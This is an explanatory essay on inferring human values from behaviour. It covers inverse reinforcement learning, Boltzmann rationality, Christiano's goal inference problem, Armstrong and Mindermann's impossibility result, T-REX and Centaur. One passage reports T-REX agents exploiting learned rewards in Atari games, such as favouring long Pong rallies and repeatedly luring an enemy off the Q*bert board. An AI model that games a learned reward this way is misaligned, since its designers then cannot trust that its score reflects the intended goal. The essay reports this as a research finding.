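# Whether inferring preferences from behaviour can align AI with human values

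## What it means to infer values from behaviour

One proposal for aligning AI with human values is to have a machine learn those values by watching people, so that nobody has to write them down in advance. In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano breaks the proposal into three steps: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better according to those preferences. Most of the difficulty is in the inference, because what people do often differs from what they value.

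Suppose a woman tells a friend that she wants to lose weight, then orders carrot cake half an hour later. A machine that is meant to work out what she values and help her get it could explain the order in three ways, and each calls for different help. If she likes cake more than she minds her weight, and the remark was small talk, the machine should have cake ready next time. If she minds her weight more but gave in to temptation, it should suggest a café that doesn't sell cake. If she wrongly believes that carrot cake is a light choice, it should mention the calories.

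*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong. In an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Evans imagines a man who has promised to clean the house and then can't resist a last-minute party. The man may be biased, or he may value living for the moment. Evans argues that a machine given only his behaviour has no obvious way to decide which.

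### Goals, planners and errors

Four terms make the café case more exact. A *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation. The woman's policy includes not only this order but also what she would eat after a bad day, with her doctor at the table, or with no cake on the menu. A *reward function* gives situations and actions a numerical score, and here it represents what she values. A *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, so it contains all her skill at getting what she wants and all her biases and slips. An *error model* describes the imperfect part of the planner, which is how her behaviour departs from what would best serve her values.

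Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write $p(R) = \pi$ to mean that the planner $p$, applied to the reward function $R$, produces the policy $\pi$. Any pair $(p, R)$ that yields the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it. In one decomposition of the cake order, the reward function ranks cake above fruit salad and the planner never makes mistakes. In another, the reward function ranks fruit salad above cake and the planner impulsively picks whatever is on the counter. The machine observes only $\pi$, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even perfect knowledge of $\pi$ does not determine a unique pair.

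### The inverse problem

Researchers usually describe the person's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they come. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. In the café, a state might record the woman's hunger, her weight and the menu. Her actions are the things she can order, and the probabilities describe how each order is likely to affect her weight.

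Writing $\gamma$ for the discount factor, the value of following a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Given an environment and a reward, ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest value. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) searches for the reward instead, using the environment and the behaviour.

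Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal, which amounts to assuming a planner with no errors. Even then they found too many answers. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), gives their central condition. Label the action that the policy prescribes in each state $a_1$. For rewards that depend only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

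$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the long-run value of each state if the person follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires that, from any state, the prescribed action leads on average to a next state at least as good as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because it makes all actions equally good. To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives, and for rewards that are small and mostly zero. These are sensible rules of thumb for choosing among the possible rewards, but they are not evidence about what the person values.

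Modellers make a similar choice about the discount factor, which Rawat and Rust note is often treated as known. In the café example that is a large assumption, because if the woman really gives little weight to next month, ordering the cake is not a mistake.

### A rule for imperfect choice

Since real people don't always take the best option, most work on learning rewards replaces the perfect planner with a noisy one. The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common model for many kinds of human feedback. In its simplest form, the probability that a person picks option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ is

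$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the best option.

Suppose that fruit salad is worth 2 to the woman and cake is worth 1, counting the later effect on her weight, and that $\beta = 1$. She then orders cake with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^2) \approx 2.72/10.11 \approx 0.27$. With $\beta = 3$, the probability falls to about 0.05.

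A machine can use the rule with Bayes' theorem to infer a person's rewards from her choices. Suppose it starts by treating two reward functions as equally likely, one with fruit salad at 2 and cake at 1, the other with the scores swapped. With $\beta = 1$, each cake order multiplies the odds in favour of the cake-loving reward by $e$, about 2.72, and each fruit salad order divides them by the same amount. After ten lunches, with seven cakes and three salads, the odds are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, which gives a probability of about 98% that she values cake more.

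That conclusion depends heavily on the kind of error that the rule allows. For any positive $\beta$, a Boltzmann-rational person facing two options picks the worse one less than half the time. Suppose someone would prefer to skip cake at lunch but gives in to temptation seven times out of ten. Over enough lunches, the rule makes this pattern nearly impossible for a person with that preference, so the machine will infer that she prefers cake. Evans and colleagues criticise treating human error as random noise for the same reason.

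Economists derived the same Boltzmann formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people make no errors. Each option carries an extra reward that the person feels and the observer cannot see, and if these hidden rewards follow a certain bell-like distribution, the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. So the 27% of lunches at which the woman orders cake could be slips, or they could be days on which she had a craving and satisfying it was the best thing for her. The mathematics is the same either way, but a machine designed to help her would need to prevent the slips and satisfy the cravings.

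Despite this, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the rule as the standard model of human choice for learning from comparisons, usually with a single fixed $\beta$ to represent all the noise in people's judgements.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and copies

IRL is easy to confuse with two related methods. A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing the task. A *comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two outputs or behaviours is better.

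| Method | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Demonstrations | A policy that acts as the demonstrator acts |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, a description of the environment and an assumed planner | A reward function |
| Learning from comparisons | Comparisons and an assumed rule for how people judge | Usually a reward function, sometimes a policy directly |

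The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference between copying and inferring with an expert who supplies example routes through a city. An imitation learner learns which way the expert turns at each junction. An IRL system looks for a way of scoring routes that gives the expert's routes good scores, such as by penalising traffic or hills. It can then plan a route between two places that the expert never visited.

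Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence, a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set has two members and the person sees both. In a demonstration, the set contains every behaviour the person could have shown, and nobody lists them. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. If a person is shown two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the second, the choice reveals a dislike of walking on the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug also reveals that the goal is worth reaching, since the person could have gone somewhere else. Demonstrations can therefore provide richer evidence, but Jeon and colleagues point out that the machine has to guess what the person was choosing from, and it may guess wrong. For example, the cake order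 reveals very little if the café had run out of fruit salad.

On this view, the woman's remark to her friend is also evidence, because she chose it over other things she could have said. But the remark and the order conflict, and how much the machine should trust each again depends on her planner.

All methods that fit a reward function also assume that a numerical score can represent what a person values. These methods include *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which learns from people's judgements of a system's outputs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies the same assumption in most approaches to alignment.

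### Why IRL looked like a route to alignment

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for IRL: teaching machines a skill from an expert's example, and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing. They did not present it as a safety proposal. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, connected it with alignment in 2014. He had come to think that machines should serve the overall quality of human experience, and he wondered how they could know what that was. While talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting on AI governance, he realised that a machine unsure of what people prefer could use some form of IRL to find out.

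Russell's case for inferring values from behaviour starts with the difficulty of specifying them directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, there is very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will still pursue an objective that is slightly wrong. For example, people say they want autonomous cars to avoid collisions, but Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that very safe cars drive too slowly and brake so often that they make passengers sick. Alexander adds that the designer would also have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. A record of good driving already reflects these trade-offs, even though nobody has assigned numbers to them.

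Such records are plentiful. In the slides for his talk *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell points to "vast amounts of evidence" of human behaviour and of people's attitudes to that behaviour. The attitudes matter in the cake case because people complain about their own lapses as well as committing them. In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and the quality of its recommended routes rose by 16 to 24%. But in the same slides Russell also calls people irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and he told Quanta Magazine that behaviour so far from rational could make true preferences very hard to reconstruct. More records of trips or lunches do not help with that if the machine misreads each one in the same way.

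The last attraction is that a reward function can transfer to new situations. Ng and Russell called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. A machine that has copied the woman's orders at one café has little basis for choosing her meals when she moves to a city with different food.

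This advantage depends on the machine finding the right reward, and a reward can fit the behaviour without being right. Rawat and Rust point out that scoring each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it reproduces the behaviour perfectly. If a new drug stopped cake from adding weight, the woman's real reward function would predict that she eats more cake, but the fitted scores would predict no change, because they only record her old habits. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching a person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose environments so that few demonstrations are needed. These results assume a known Boltzmann planner, so they make the reward transfer to new environments only for people whose errors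 the machine can already model.

Russell's later proposal builds on IRL. Its principles are that a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. He and his colleagues developed these ideas into *assistance games*, in which the person can also act to teach the machine.

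### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The importance of an error in the inferred reward depends on how the machine will use that reward. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function, in effect a reward function, from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function has to capture what humans care about well enough that a system far more capable than any person could pursue it and leave people better off than they could have made themselves. To test whether the idea works in principle before considering practical limits, Shah allows the method unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a simulated person with false memories in any situation and observe what they do.

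*Narrow value learning* aims to help within one domain. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives the examples of an assistant learning that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. A narrow assistant may correct mistakes that the user would recognise as such, but it does not pursue very different short-term goals for the sake of what the user supposedly wants in the long run. For the woman in the café, it finds a table, reads out the menu and perhaps reminds her of what she said about her weight, whereas an ambitious assistant has to decide how much cake she should eat over her life.

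Much of the published work on IRL is narrow in this sense. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its method performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for teaching a machine a skill, but not for building one that is supposed to do much better than the expert, since a reward function that is good enough for matching someone may be a badly wrong guide to surpassing them.

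The critics, including Shah, direct their case at the ambitious version. Christiano doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many of the cases that version would have to settle. He also argues that the narrow version is more useful for safety than it looks. A machine might learn robust everyday goals, such as keeping its user in effective control of it, and keep asking questions as circumstances change, without needing a theory of the good life. But he grants that the ambitious version still matters, because people will eventually want machines to make plans much better than their own, in ways they would never have thought of. That goes well beyond correcting slips they can recognise themselves.

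## The argument that doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes

A machine that is meant to make better plans than people cannot simply do what people do. It needs to know which parts of their behaviour to improve on, and Christiano argues that nobody knows how to teach it that. He likes the general approach of inferring goals from behaviour and calls it a particularly promising angle on AI safety. But he thinks it rests on an optimistic assumption, namely that researchers can model a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that the person is imperfectly pursuing. He does not number the steps of his argument, which comes to this:

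1. People have values, and their behaviour serves those values imperfectly.
2. People will want machines that act better than the people they learn from.
3. A perfect predictor of someone's behaviour yields only a copy of that behaviour, so any improvement has to come from the error model.
4. Predictive accuracy cannot teach a machine an error model, because it does not show which behaviour to discard.

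If all four hold, a machine that only gets better at predicting people never learns how to improve on them, however much data it has, so the error model has to come from somewhere else. Christiano expects that writing one by hand would be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour, and the error models that IRL researchers use, such as Boltzmann rationality, are very simple.

The third premise limits what imitation can achieve. In machine learning, a more accurate model is normally better, and that standard is enough for matching an expert. It is not enough for surpassing one, because a perfectly accurate model leads to "human mimicry and no farther". An IRL system can go farther because it splits the policy into a reward function and a planner, keeps the reward function, and replaces the planner with a stronger one. It drops whatever it attributed to the planner and pursues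 whatever it attributed to the reward function harder than the person ever did. The error model therefore determines every change that the machine makes, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair".

### A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for viruses

Antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Suppose a doctor still prescribes them to 30 of every 100 patients who have a viral infection, and a machine is trained on her records to predict what she prescribes. It will learn to expect about 30 prescriptions, and with more data it will learn which patients get them, perhaps those who have a high fever, ask for pills, or come in last on a Friday. If this machine were put in charge of the clinic, it would prescribe antibiotics to the same patients she would, and its high accuracy would not reveal that anything was wrong.

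To do better, the machine needs a model of why she writes them. She may mistake some viral infections for bacterial ones, in which case she needs a better test. She may be prescribing out of habit, even when she knows that the infection is viral. A test would then waste money, and the machine should instead interrupt the routine, for instance by requiring her to type a reason before the prescription goes through. Or she may want to please patients who came expecting pills. If pleasing them is one of her values, the prescriptions are not errors. A machine that pursued her values more skilfully than she does might well prescribe to more than 30 patients, because it would be better at identifying who would leave happier with pills.

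More observation can settle part of this. If she stops prescribing as soon as a laboratory result confirms a virus, misdiagnosis explains her behaviour better than habit does. If she prescribes less to patients who say they would rather avoid pills, the wish to please must play some part. But she might defend that wish, because she thinks helping patients feel cared for is worth some wasted drugs, or it might be a dread of awkward conversations that she would love to be rid of. Either kind of doctor could write the same prescriptions in every circumstance. The machine could ask her, but her answer would be more behaviour to interpret, like the remark about losing weight in the café case.

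### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano isolates this difficulty by removing all the practical obstacles. He imagines a machine with unlimited computation and access to a person's complete policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because every real machine faces a harder one. He considers it wide open, and thinks that even a version in which a person makes simple decisions in a toy universe would be very hard.

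These terms make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The table covers situations that will never occur, so it includes what the doctor would say about her prescribing after a year of thinking about it. The answer does not have to be a reward function, and it only has to be roughly right. If no known method succeeds even on these terms, the obstacle is not a shortage of data or computing power, and there is no reason to expect it to shrink as both grow. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour and good emulations of experts, but he worries about what would still be missing.

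Saying that nobody knows how to do this leaves open whether it can be done. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved the stronger claim that one version of the task is impossible. With the lookup table, the machine could look up what the doctor would say she wants after long and well-informed reflection, and take her at her word. But somebody has to choose what she reflects on. A year spent reading clinical trials and a year spent reading drug advertisements are both sequences of observations in the table, and she might come out of them with different views. Saying that the trials would inform her and the advertisements would mislead her requires a view about what misleads people, which is already part of an error model.

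Christiano's deeper reason for pessimism is that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would therefore most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone is looking for. He can imagine cognitive science solving the problem, but he thinks cognitive scientists are more likely to report that the question was not well defined.

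### Whether there are values to find

If the question is not well defined, the first premise is false. A good deal of philosophy and economics points that way.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Online content moderators, for example, have to balance free expression against safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. On Berlin's view there are no correct weights for these values, so a machine cannot find them in the moderators' decisions. One technical reply is to keep several scores instead of one, and to rule out only options that another option beats on one score and at least matches on the rest. Spizzirri answers that the machine still has to pick one of the remaining options, so it must weight the scores, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time.

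That answer is weaker than it looks. Berlin's thesis is influential but disputed, and even if he is right, a machine that only avoids the plainly worse options does better than people who sometimes choose them. For example, an antibiotic that cures nothing, gives the patient a rash and does not please him is worse by every standard the doctor could have. If her values really do not rank the remaining options, picking one arbitrarily does not go against her values.

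*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a different worry, about the form that values take. A reward function adds up scores for single states and actions, so it cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise unless each state records that the person made one. It also has to rank every pair of outcomes. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good. The paper cites experiments that found such gaps in real people's preferences. It also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts like health or honesty, and that a record of preferences without the reasons is a poor guide to how they would judge anything new. For example, if someone offered the doctor harmless sugar pills to hand out instead of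 antibiotics, her choice would depend on what she thinks about deceiving patients, and her past prescriptions are little evidence of that.

These are serious objections to reward functions, and so to most of IRL. They matter less for Christiano's problem, which accepts any reasonable representation of what a person wants, including one that uses several scores and leaves some options unranked.

Economists have had the same argument about welfare. They traditionally assumed that people's choices reveal consistent preferences, and judged policies by how well they satisfied those preferences. Once experiments showed how inconsistent choices can be, many behavioural economists proposed treating the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences the person would have acted on without them. This is called *preference purification*, and it is close to ambitious value learning with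 a policy-maker in place of the machine.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use well-known experiments to argue against it. In one, researchers asked students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and the median student valued the mug at $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and asked what price they would sell it back for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could take home the same things, so the gap looks irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, but this does not show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

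Infante and colleagues then imagine a man called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. They suppose he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact about nutrition. He now knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and what the fruit would do for his health. If those facts don't settle which is worth more to him, he can go on taking whichever is displayed more prominently without violating any principle of reasoning. Removing Joe's errors might not reveal a preference, because he may never have had one. On their account, purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they find no support for that assumption in psychology.

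Defenders of purified preferences deny that they need any such agent. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, disputes the charges that these preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers an account based on *structural rationality*, meaning consistency among a person's attitudes, rather than on a faultless reasoning process inside the head.

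Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, gets round this dispute by conceding a lot. She grants that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, and asks whether that fixes what the preferences should be. In her example you are looking for a flat:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

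You prefer flat D to flat C because it is bigger and has a shorter commute. You prefer flat E to D because it is bigger and closer to nature. You prefer C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. These preferences form a circle, so by the standard theory at least one of them has to change. But neither the theory nor your desire for space, a short commute and nature necessarily determines which one. Thoma argues that until you make up your mind, there may be no fact about which flat is best for you. A machine designed to correct your error could detect that there was one, but would have no way to identify the mistaken preference.

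Infante and colleagues still accept that households make a mistake when they buy the same energy on a needlessly expensive tariff, since it is fair to assume that they would rather pay less for an identical product. The rest of the argument requires only this weaker version of the first premise, that people do worse by their own standards in some of their choices. Where even the weaker version fails, value learning is no better off, because a machine cannot recover a ranking that does not exist. Rejecting the first premise therefore gives a further reason to doubt the ambitious version of value learning. The critics accordingly propose different targets. Thoma points to methods in welfare economics that leave some options unranked, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of with its user's preferences.

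### Beating the demonstrator

The second premise is reasonably safe, but it covers a limited range of cases. The argument concerns the quality of decisions, and for many uses the quality of human decisions is good enough. A faithful copy of a good doctor would greatly benefit a town that has no doctor, even if no single decision were better than hers. The argument also concerns only machines that infer their goals from behaviour. The rules of Go define winning, so a program can surpass every human player without inferring anything about what the players want.

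The third premise is easier to dispute, because a very crude error model is sometimes enough. Suppose the doctor treats sore throats correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise slips at random. A machine that always does what she does most often will be right every time. Its error model is that rare actions are mistakes, which works well when slips are random. Like the Boltzmann rule, this model fails when errors are frequent. If she gives in to seven out of ten patients who demand antibiotics, the machine will give in to all of them.

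Extra thinking time works in a similar way. The machine could do what the doctor would do if she had a whole day for each patient instead of ten minutes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours giving more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation, which seems right for diagnosis. It is less clearly right for the wish to please, since a day also gives her more time to find reasons to give in.

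In narrow domains the goal may be so plain that a machine needs little more than speed to do better than people. If a driver crossing town misses a short cut, a machine that assumes he does not know all the roads, and searches more routes than he could, will do better. Christiano concedes that simple error models have been good enough in such domains so far, and that the approach can work for driving from one point to another. He doubts that it will work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

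The best-known early demonstration that a machine could learn from poor performers and surpass them came from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, does not assume that the demonstrations are nearly optimal. It requires somebody to rank them from worst to best, and then trains a neural network to score game states so that better-ranked recordings get higher totals. For recordings $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ and a learned reward $\hat{r}$, the network gives the probability that $\tau_j$ is the better one as

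$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) \approx \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat{r}(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat{r}(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat{r}(s)}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, applied to a choice between two recordings. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ until these probabilities agree with the ranking. Ordinary reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well on $\hat{r}$.

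For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took twelve recordings of mediocre play by a program at successive stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score display and the number of lives from the network. They compared their method with BCO, which copies behaviour, and GAIL, a leading IRL method of the time.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
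|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. BCO and GAIL never matched the best demonstration's score. Trained on correctly ranked recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games.

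This result fits Christiano's argument rather well, because the improvement came from the ranking. It refutes the idea that a machine can never outdo its demonstrators, but he did not hold that idea. An ordinary IRL method treats a clumsy recording as evidence of what the player wants, whereas T-REX treats one at the bottom of the ranking as evidence of what to avoid. T-REX can do this because someone has supplied exactly the information that, according to the fourth premise, prediction cannot supply. Brown and colleagues mention an older result of the same kind, in which Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if it is told in advance which features of a situation are good and which are bad.

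The experiments do show how little of this information may be needed. When Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking with the judgements of paid online workers, who ordered between 63 and 88% of pairs correctly depending on the game, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. In simulated robot tasks, they used no judges and assumed that later attempts were better than earlier ones. This worked about as well on most of the tasks, because the demonstrator really was improving at what the researchers cared about. But a doctor might prescribe more antibiotics over twenty years because she learns that a prescription ends the visit sooner. A machine that ranked her later years above her earlier ones would infer that more antibiotics are better.

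T-REX also failed on some games, scoring zero on Hero, where the best demonstration had earned 13,235 points. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that were neither won nor lost by much. On Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the policy still scored very well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The researchers could tell the good surprise from the bad ones because Atari games have scores, but there is no such score for how well a machine serves a person's values.

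### A model of ten million choices

The fourth premise would be in doubt if a model trained only to predict people learned to separate their mistakes from their aims. The most ambitious model to test this on is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on 160 psychological experiments written out in plain English, which included 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. The training rewarded Centaur only for giving high probability to each participant's next response, whether it was wise or foolish.

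Centaur predicted people's choices very well. For participants it had not seen, it assigned a geometric average probability of about 64% to the choices they made, against about 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It beat those models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also predicted people well in experiments outside its training data. One of these had three slot machines, where the training experiments had two or more than three, and another tested logical reasoning, a subject deliberately left out of the training data.

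Centaur's results also support the imitation ceiling. When Binz and colleagues let it play a game of repeated choices between two slot machines by itself, it scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In a task that required guessing the moves of either human players or an artificial agent, it guessed correctly 64% of the time for the humans and only 35% for the artificial agent, much like the people in the original study.

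One published use of Centaur comes closer to the question of mistakes. In an experiment on consumer choice, participants saw two products with ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others, and said which they preferred. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more favourable ratings. A rule that combined the two strategies fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a person could understand it.

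This discovery about how people decide supplies one part of an error model, a description of their shortcuts, but it does not classify the shortcuts as errors. Following the better expert might be a sensible response to the experts' reliability, or it might be undue deference to authority. To decide which, a researcher needs a standard, such as choosing the product that is more likely to be good, and the measure of fit doesn't contain one. Two decompositions of the same policy fit every possible record of choices equally well, even if one classifies as a mistake what the other classifies as a goal.

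Other researchers doubt that Centaur models human thought at all. Musslick (2025) considers it a significant step in prediction but not yet a reliable simulator of participants, and according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. For *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than the specialised models' on all four tasks. The researchers suspect that it relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. If so, a model can predict people's choices rather well without any statement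 of what they were trying to do.

A defender of value learning could reply that Centaur's training data include many tasks in which the goal is known. In the slot-machine game, for example, participants are supposed to win points. Combining that goal with Centaur's predictions gives a detailed model of people's errors in the game, which might carry over to situations where nobody knows the goal. But the experimenters chose that goal, and even in the laboratory they are assuming that participants share it. A participant who clicks at random so that she can go home early makes many mistakes by the experimenters' standard, though perhaps none if she is judged by her own goal of leaving early.

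## The proof that behaviour alone does not fix a person's values

Armstrong and Mindermann make assumptions about as generous as Christiano's. Their machine is given a person's complete policy and the environment, and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. They prove that the policy does not determine a unique split. They also argue that choosing the simplest split would not help, though part of that argument rests on a conjecture.

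### Which ambiguities matter

Amin and Singh showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that much of the ambiguity Ng and Russell found in IRL is harmless or can be resolved.

The harmless part comes from the choice of units. If a person scores four meals at 1, 2, 3 and 4, a machine that scores them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 will make the same plans for her in any environment as one that uses her own scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policy is best. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents, and call it *representational* unidentifiability.

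The fixable part, *experimental* unidentifiability, comes from watching someone in too few environments. Suppose the woman in the café example walks there through a park every day. She may enjoy the park, or it may just be the shortest way. If the city opens a shorter route along a main road and she still walks through the park, the machine can infer that she enjoys the park. Amin and Singh proved that a learner that can change the environment freely needs a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward function, apart from its units.

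A person with a known amount of Boltzmann noise leaves a similar gap. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), her behaviour in one environment determines her reward function only up to a term that depends on the state. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and write $s'$ for the next state. Then the reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

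leads to the same behaviour as $r$. It pays the person for arriving in a state and takes the payment back when she leaves, with an adjustment for the delay. The payments cancel except for one that depends on where she started, which she cannot change. So a woman who loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it could behave exactly like one who is indifferent to both. But the payments cancel only for one set of transition probabilities, which is why the proof that Rawat and Rust cite can remove this ambiguity by adding a second environment.

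All of these results assume the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the person's level of rationality is unknown. Observing the person in more environments does not solve this problem, because the machine could record her actions in every environment and still be unable to identify which were mistakes.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The one-line proof is to let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. For example, the woman's only aim could be to lose all her teeth, and she would still eat her cakes and salads and go to her dental appointments if her planner produced that behaviour whatever she wanted.

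The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner capable of producing the policy, some reward function makes it do so. A perfect planner can produce any policy, given a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. So if a researcher assumes that people are rational and then finds a reward function that fits their behaviour, the fit is no evidence that they are rational.

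A machine that reasons with probabilities runs into the same obstacle. To update its beliefs about a reward function $R$, it needs to know how likely the policy would be if $R$ were correct:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

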